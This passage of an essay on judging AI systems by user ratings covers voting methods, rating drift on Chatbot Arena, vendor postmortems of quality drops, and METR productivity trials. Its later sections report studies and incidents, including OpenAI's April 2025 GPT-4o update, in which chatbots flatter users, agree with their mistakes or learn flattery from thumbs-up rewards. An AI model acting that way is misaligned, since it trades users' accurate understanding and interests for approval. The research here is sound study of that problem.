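Other ways of counting the same votes avoid some of these problems. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any rival. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets 100%, as X does in the example above, with or without Z. If three models form a cycle in which each beats the next by 80% to 20%, each gets a third, whereas a ranking would have to be either arbitrary or a three-way tie.

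*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points to how the method treats copies. If a company enters ten identical versions of a model, the copies split the probability that the one model would have had, and the other models' probabilities don't change. With Borda counts, extra copies can change the order of the other models, just as adding Z did.

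Maximal lotteries also have a theoretical advantage when the goal is average benefit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how far a voting method can fall short by dividing the highest average benefit that any choice could provide by the average benefit of the method's choice. The worst-case ratio depends on β, which measures how reliably people vote for the answer that benefits them more. For large β, the ratio is about β/2 for maximal lotteries, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio from a single vote per person. For Borda counts, it is at least about β. With β at 10, a maximal lottery could provide as little as a fifth of the best possible average benefit, and a Borda count roughly a tenth. These extremes come from specially constructed cases and don't show which method does better on typical votes.

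Maximal lotteries can still neglect large minorities. In the example, X gets 100% even though 40% of users rank it last. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem can't be detected from the totals for each pair of models. It describes two populations that produce identical totals for six models, although everybody's favourite is among the top three in one population and 40% of people like those three least in the other. Any method that uses only the totals, including a maximal lottery, must treat the two populations alike.

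They propose asking each person for several comparisons, which shows which preferences go together. They then look for a ranking in which no model outside the top k is preferred to all of those k by much more than 1/k of users. In the second population, 40% of users prefer an excluded model to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so the model has a claim to a place among them.

Khalaf and colleagues use group labels instead. On Arena data, the ordinary maximal lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did less well with some language groups. Their robust version maximises the win rate in the worst-served group, and it split the probability among four models. In tests on new votes, the robust version improved results for the worst-served groups and slightly worsened them for the best-served ones. It can protect only groups that the analyst has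 labelled.

### What personalised answers are worth

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates of people's tastes to calculate how much a company could gain by giving different users different answers. They simulated 1,000 users and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts. The table shows how often users would prefer each method's answer to the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. A figure of 50% would mean no gain.

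| Method | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Tell Gemini 2.5 Pro what this user likes | 68% |
| Tell six models what this user likes, then pick the best of their answers with and without these instructions | 77% |

The last two results come from a smaller test with 100 prompts and 100 simulated users. Knowing the user helped more than knowing only the prompt. If each user had to stay with one model, 53% would be better off with a model other than the one that is best on average.

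Part of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. Picking each user's best of ten answers from Gemini alone gave a win rate of 61%. A company would also have to learn each user's tastes, and after 40 votes from a user the predicted win rate was 60% instead of 65%. Choosing a model before it writes anything would be cheaper, but the win rate with tastes learned from 40 votes was only 54%.

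No real person judged these personalised answers. The estimated tastes determined both which answer each simulated user received and how much that user liked it, so errors in the estimates could inflate the gains. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement from telling Gemini what users like, and a link counts towards that improvement even if it doesn't work.

The Arena data also can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. Someone may want a table for one question and a single sentence for the next. If much of the estimated variation comes from passing tastes, a user's past votes will be less useful than the simulation suggests.

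### One number or several

An average is useful when someone has to choose one system for a whole group. For example, a school that buys one chatbot for all its pupils needs an average over those pupils. HUMAINE also shows that different groups often rank the same model first. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on at least four of the five criteria (the paper is inconsistent about communication style) and among older people in both countries.

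Splitting the data into groups also makes each result less precise. A satisfaction rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 answers, but about 14 with 50 answers. HUMAINE's 22 groups and five criteria produce 110 group results for each model, and some will look striking by chance.

Two studies of Arena votes exaggerate how much people disagree. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, but 0.43 with Elo, which updates scores after each vote. Both methods used the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain the gap. Some users had cast only 25 votes, too few to rank up to 20 models reliably.

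Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that five rankings, selected from rankings for different groups of votes, "cover" 96% of Arena votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But they count a vote as covered if any of the five predicts its winner with enough confidence. Even if people voted at random, two rankings would together cover nearly every vote that has a winner if one had large gaps between models and the other was its exact reverse.

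There is better evidence that language groups disagree about particular models. Khalaf and colleagues looked at the five pairs of Arena models that divided language groups most. When two voters were picked at random from different groups, there was a 42–47% chance that the majorities of their groups preferred different models. The figure for a typical pair is lower, since these five were the most divisive.

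Reporting by group also prevents a serious mistake caused by Simpson's paradox. Suppose a third model, P, satisfies 78% of programmers and 58% of casual users, slightly less than M in both groups. If 60% of P's users are programmers, its average is 70%. If only 30% of M's users are programmers, its average is 66%. A buyer who saw only the averages would choose P, even though it is worse for both groups.

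As with the characteristics of quality in use, an evaluator can publish a separate score for each group with enough data, along with a total for a stated mix of users. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight Arena's prompt categories, though only ten people tried it in their study. With two models and two groups, the only extra figure needed is the share of users at which the lead changes. If an evaluator reports that N leads M whenever programmers make up less than 43% of users, a company whose users are 35% programmers can see that N suits it better, and that an increase of about eight points would reverse the result.

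## Ratings that change while the AI system does not

Premise 5 also requires a score to mean the same thing over time. In the OpenAI forum post *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a subscriber describes a "honeymoon phase" after each new model, followed by a slow decline. OpenAI may have changed the system after launch, or the subscriber may have got used to the new model, given it harder work and noticed more of its mistakes. Ratings would fall in either case, and also if later users were harder to please than early ones.

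### Votes on models that stayed the same

One way to separate the explanations is to look at ratings of a system that can't have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Chatbot Arena's public log. They kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, which were either dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with published weights. They excluded 23 model names under which a company could swap one model for another. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

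The study depends on Arena's "both are bad" button. In its model of a vote, q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose a voter rates the answers 5 and 6 out of 10. With a threshold of 4, the voter picks the second answer. With a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both, although the second is still better.

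Voters can reject the same two models' answers more often because they raise their threshold, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because something outside the models, such as harder prompts, makes the answers worse. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases, which can't be distinguished using the votes.

Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.1). The mean share was 17.1%. Most pairs were on the site only briefly, so this trend combines many short, overlapping comparisons. A simpler check uses the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

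Voters' choices between the two models changed much less. Among votes that picked one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points over the whole period. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same period. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months before partly recovering. Few people voted then, so the evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from 2024.

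A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes across all of Arena doesn't reflect this improvement. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Whether the voters really changed

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations by restricting the comparison:

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Increase per month |
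|---|---|---|
| – | All frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to Arena's page | Votes between one page update and the next | 1.03 points |
| Different voters | Votes from the same identifier, seen for at least a month | 1.90 points |
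| Different voters and pairs | Votes from the same identifier on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 points |

The increase remains in every test, but the restrictions on prompts, models and page updates each reduce it by a quarter to two fifths. Part of this reduction may come from the restrictions covering different models and months. Each test also deals mainly with one cause, so several causes together could explain more of the increase than any one alone.

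Prompts are the hardest to rule out, because the log doesn't contain their text. Chen and colleagues had only general information such as language, length and seven difficulty tags, which explained about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. They calculated that unrecorded differences between prompts would need 36 times as strong an influence as the recorded ones to produce the whole trend, if a complete description of the prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation. If it could explain 10%, an influence 2.7 times as strong would be enough. I think 10% is quite possible, since whether an answer is good depends heavily on the exact question.

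Some of the rise also seems too sudden to come from voters gradually getting used to better AI. The share jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. Without the last week, the trend is still upward, at 1.56 points a month.

Arena identified voters by network address, which weakens the evidence about "the same voter". Everyone in an office or student residence may share one address, and one person may vote from several. A rise within an address could therefore partly reflect different people using it.

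Newcomers became harsher too. An address's first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the address first appeared. People may have raised their standards by using AI elsewhere, although later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so any adjustment seems to take longer than a single comparison.

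The study is strong evidence that "both are bad" came to mean something different on Arena, and reasonable evidence that voters' standards were a large part of the reason. Its title goes further than its data, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left out models that companies could change under the same name and so can't say whether users were wrong about those. The data also end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since.

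### Correcting scores with frozen models

The same votes offer a way to correct for the drift. For each of 18 frozen models with enough votes, Chen and colleagues:

1. set aside all pairs that included the model;
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much the share of "both are bad" votes had changed by each month;
3. subtracted these monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs;
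4. measured the trend that remained.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average increase of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average increase was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant increase, and one had a significant decrease.

A company could do the same for a product that does change. Suppose voters reject its answers 15% of the time in January and 21% in April, while rejections of frozen reference models rise from 17% to 22%. The rise for the reference models accounts for five of the product's six points. The remaining point could come from changes to the product, or from sampling error if there are few votes.

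Subtracting the change in the reference models' ratings from the change in the product's removes the effect of any shared cause, whether prompts got harder or voters' standards rose. A successful correction therefore doesn't show that voters became pickier. The correction works only if the reference models stay the same in practice, including the hardware and instructions they run with, and receive the same kinds of prompts as the product.

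Chen and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without the correction, because users' needs may have grown. Tenants may give a letter a lower rating because they are bored with its style, even though it still works as well as before. But if they now ask the chatbot to prepare a whole court case, the context of use has changed.

### When users were right

Users can also be right that a system has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it made more formatting mistakes in code. But it improved at questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime-number task. A programmer who complained and a researcher who was pleased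 could both have been right about the same update.

#### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system ignore the most probable next word.

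The routing bug began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers, the share peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

An invented example shows why this kind of fault can be hard to see in averages. If 10% of answers are normally bad, and 30% are bad on the wrong servers, sending 0.8% of requests to those servers raises the overall rate of bad answers only from 10% to 10.2%. Even sending 16% of requests there raises it only to 13.2%. But someone whose whole conversation stays on a wrong server gets three times as many bad answers as usual, while a colleague on a normal server may notice nothing.

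Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to link them to that day's traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs".

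#### Claude Code in 2026

A similar problem arose the following spring, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What internal checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
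| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing: code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed it |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | No decline at first; a 3% drop on one evaluation in a later, broader set |

Tests had detected the loss from the first change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It had made the change because users complained about long waits, and reversed it when they said they would rather have better answers by default. The second problem was hard to reproduce because it only affected conversations that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff.

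None of these changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, so testing the models there would have revealed no problem, even though Claude Code users were getting worse results. The system people use can therefore change without any change to the model.

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback from inside the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples" made the fixes possible. The number of complaints was less helpful, because at first the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that during the delay some customers cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

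#### A mixed case at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent Codex had a less clear result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team took the complaints seriously even though neither its own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. Engineers traced reported conversations to the hardware that had processed them, tested every recent version of the software and reviewed more than 100 code changes.

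They found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make answers switch language affected less than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions became so long that the software had to summarise earlier material, which lowered performance. The context of use had changed, although much of the system had not and the judges may not have either.

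Users also said Codex had become slower, although the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. In some reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt. This may explain the complaints, since a whole task could take longer even if each response was faster.

These cases show that complaints can reveal faults that evaluations miss. They don't show how often complaints are justified, because companies have more reason to publish a detailed account when they find a fault than when they find nothing.

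### When standards fall

Standards can also fall, so that ratings rise more than quality does. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. In an earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to lower standards, and some of the rest to greater satisfaction.

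One explanation for rating inflation is that buyers are reluctant to give bad feedback. If customers avoid anyone with fewer than five stars, a four-star rating can hurt a seller, so a buyer who wants to avoid trouble gives five. As more buyers do this, four stars looks even worse. When one marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback and kept it private, buyers were candid. Scores began to rise after the marketplace made this feedback public.

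The same pressure is probably weak when someone gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs down, because no seller will see it and complain. It could be stronger in public reviews of a small developer's app if the developer replies to critics. If some users become more generous while others become pickier, the average rating can stay the same even though neither group's ratings mean what they used to.

### Telling the two explanations apart

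An evaluator who sees ratings fall can start with evidence that is cheap to collect:

| Evidence | If the system changed | If the judges changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of frozen models over the same months | Stay about the same | Fall by a similar amount |
| Fixed test questions, put to the live product | Scores often fall | Scores stay about the same |
| Timing | Often a sudden drop after an update | Usually a gradual decline |
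| Who complains | Often users of one version, setting or server | Users of all of them |

None of these is conclusive alone. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly and found the sudden changes one would expect from updates. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, then its performance appeared stable until another change between June and July. But the three separate changes to Claude Code together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Arena's sudden jump in August 2024 occurred even though the models were frozen. Test questions can also miss a real fault, as Anthropic's did.

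For a more direct test, the company first saves a random sample of prompts and answers from the live product and has people judge whether each answer is acceptable. Months later, it gives the current product the same prompts and asks a similar panel to judge the old and new answers without saying which is which.

Suppose the January panel accepts 80% of January's answers. In July, a new panel accepts 74% of those answers and 70% of the system's July answers. Of the 10-point fall, six points come from the change of judges, because the January answers haven't changed, and four come from the system, because the same panel judged both sets.

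With 1,000 prompts, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.9 points if different people judge the old and new answers. If the same person judges both answers to a prompt, and the two verdicts differ for 20% of prompts, the margin falls to about 2.8 points. The company should leave out prompts whose correct answer has changed since January, such as questions about the news, because they would make the old answers look worse than they were. It should also include long conversations and resumed sessions, since a test of single questions would have missed the bug that appeared only after an hour's break.

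## Whether a satisfied user has been well served

A blind panel can show that people like July's answers less than January's, but not whether either set did anyone any good. Premise 6 holds that satisfied users also tend to be the ones who reached their goals, at a reasonable cost and without harm to themselves or others. This premise runs together liking an answer, believing that it helped, and being helped by it. Any one of them can occur without the other two, as with these tenants who want their deposits back:

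- Liking: one tenant enjoys a chatbot's jokes about landlords but knows that they haven't brought the money any closer.
- Believing: another finds the chatbot tedious but credits its letter with getting the deposit back, when the landlord had already sent the money.
- Being helped: a third is annoyed by the answer and calls it useless, but remembers the filing deadline it mentioned and so doesn't miss it.

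A thumbs-up is mostly evidence that the user liked the answer, and the survey question "Did this help?" measures whether the user believes it helped. An answer helps if the user ends up better off than they would have been without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

### Star ratings and laboratory tests

In *Navigating by the stars*, the marketing researchers De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. They used the scores as an independent measure of quality, and chose categories in which products differ mainly in quality, not taste.

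The user ratings agreed poorly with the test scores. According to CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university at the time, the higher-rated of two products performs better in tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. User ratings also did not predict resale prices, and they were higher for more expensive products.

Part of the problem is that many averages came from too few ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, an average of 20 ratings has a margin of error of about half a star, more than the gap between many competing products.

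Simonson, Winer and Fader, and Kozinets published replies to the paper. Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters, according to *Star wars*, the response by De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein. Someone can give a vacuum cleaner five stars because it is quiet and fits in the cupboard, without misjudging its suction. On this view, ratings rightly measure what owning the product is like, so a weak link with laboratory scores is not a flaw.

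De Langhe and colleagues maintain that performance matters. Their resale result is harder to attribute to taste, because people who buy used vacuum cleaners presumably value quietness too. If ratings reflected any kind of lasting value, they should predict resale prices at least slightly.

The dispute matters more for some benefits than for others. Parents' ratings are good evidence that a car seat is easy to buckle, but poor evidence that it protects a child in a crash, because hardly any of the parents have been in a crash with it.

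### Developers who believed AI had made them faster

Programmers can usually tell whether their code runs, which may help them judge an AI tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how well they judge one in a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

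The developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced task time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long a task would take, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The effect of AI is harder to judge because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

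The result applies to people who knew large, mature projects very well. Becker and colleagues say AI could still have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The tools in that trial are now old. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

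METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three, the true saving is 27.5%. But if the developer holds back those three, the measured saving is only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

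METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the 2025 slowdown is poor evidence about current tools. But users don't become better at judging how much time they save just because the tools improve. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast. METR doubts that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

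Respondents also estimated, looking back, that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The respondents may still have been right, because they weren't the trial's participants and value isn't the same as speed. Checking their estimates would require measuring their work with and without AI.

### How people rate flattery

An AI system can also give a user a false belief and get a better rating for it. One way this can happen is through sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

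*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how sycophantic AI affects people's judgement of conflicts. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version ended up more convinced that they had been right, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 0.5 points.

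Yet participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

This experiment measured intentions, not actual apologies, and had no independent verdict on who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and sycophantic answers again made them feel more in the right. Making the answers warmer and more human-like had no significant effect on this, so agreement seems to have mattered more than tone.

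In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for a strongly sycophantic one. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the versions, they gave the accuracy-first version the lowest satisfaction ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

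The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails with the AI's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

Extra flattery doesn't necessarily raise ratings. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version got no higher ratings than the one without special instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic.

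Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found that sycophantic advice can help. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

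These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared using a chatbot with not using one. One-sided advice can contain enough information to be better than none and still be worse than candid advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

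Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, which works only if they recognise it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily told the more sycophantic ones from the others. But most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) didn't notice sycophancy while they were trying to fix machine-learning programs. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant relied on it too much and performed poorly. People may recognise flattery when asked to look for it and still miss it when they are busy with a task.

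Sycophancy also seems to be more common on subjects where users are unlikely to notice a mistake. Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, whose classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Thumbs-up ratings from everyday use also suggest that people sometimes approve of answers that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, although the study doesn't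 show whether they had pressed thumbs up.

### When ratings become a training target

Errors in ratings do more damage when a company uses the ratings to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If users give high ratings for something other than being helped, the model learns to provide more of it.

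Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and praising the user adds 15 percentage points to both:

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Current version, no praise | 80% | 56% |
| No mistakes, no praise | 100% | 60% |
| Same accuracy as now, with praise | 80% | 71% |
| Agrees with users' mistakes, with praise | 60% | 67% |

Thumbs-up ratings are informative here, because correct answers get more of them. But adding praise raises the score by 15 points, while eliminating every mistake raises it by only 4. The last version makes twice as many mistakes as the current one and still scores 11 points higher.

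#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

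The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

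OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But feedback after the release also helped OpenAI see that something was wrong. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let testers' doubts block a release even when user trials look good.

#### Why Meta stopped short of training on thumbs

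Meta develops AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind them. The team trained smaller models to predict how users would react to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up. These predictions largely agreed with the team's main reward model, which had learned from the choices of trained annotators. But the team found four reasons not to use them directly as a reward:

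- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when the model needed more information.
- Thumbs up clustered at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. Training on them would have encouraged flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied by task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognising the task instead of judging the answer.
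- The predictor relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of each bias and base these findings on a small study. They kept the thumbs predictor, but only to help rank several candidate answers from the model, the best of which became training examples. Users' reactions still had some influence, but they no longer trained the model directly to raise its predicted share of thumbs up.

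The main reward could fail too, as it did with version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. But in a seven-day test with real users, engagement per active user fell 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and aim to keep both below 65%. Engagement, like popularity, is only indirect evidence that people are better off.

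### When satisfaction is most of the benefit

Meta's characters are meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being, so much of their benefit is how they make people feel. If a parent asks for a bedtime story and the child loves it, an evaluator has little else to check. The same is true of style, since someone who prefers the warmer of two birthday messages can't be wrong about that preference.

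Some people value affirmation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them. But some users defended the chatbot's affirming manner, including one who wrote as a mental health professional.

Evaluators can also measure the wrong outcome. METR's first trial measured time, but some of the developers in it said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Finishing later but less tired may be worthwhile, and the developer is the best judge of that. Experts can also be wrong about the effects of AI, as most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were.

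But people who know what they want can't always tell whether they got it. The tenant knows better than any evaluator whether the deposit is worth fighting for, but may not know whether the law cited in the letter is still in force. Even someone who enjoys every conversation with a companion chatbot may later wish they had spent the time with friends.

An evaluator can let users set the goal and still check the result. This means asking a random sample of users what they want to achieve before they start, then finding out weeks later whether they achieved it. Suppose two chatbots that help tenants recover deposits get these results:

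| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who got their deposit back | 70% | 80% |
| Other users who got their deposit back | 50% | 60% |
| All users who got their deposit back | 66% | 74% |

For both chatbots, satisfied users did better than other users, as premise 6 requires. Yet A has more satisfied users, while B helps users get more deposits back, perhaps because B tells people about weaknesses in their case that they would rather not hear. An analyst who measured success rates only for A's users and applied them to B would estimate a 64% success rate for B and rank the two chatbots in the wrong order.

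Some of these tenants would have got their money back without any chatbot. To find out how many, the evaluator can offer B to a random half of a group of tenants who don't yet use a chatbot, and follow up both halves. If 74% of those offered B and 60% of the others recover their deposits, offering B led to about 14 more recovered deposits for every 100 tenants.
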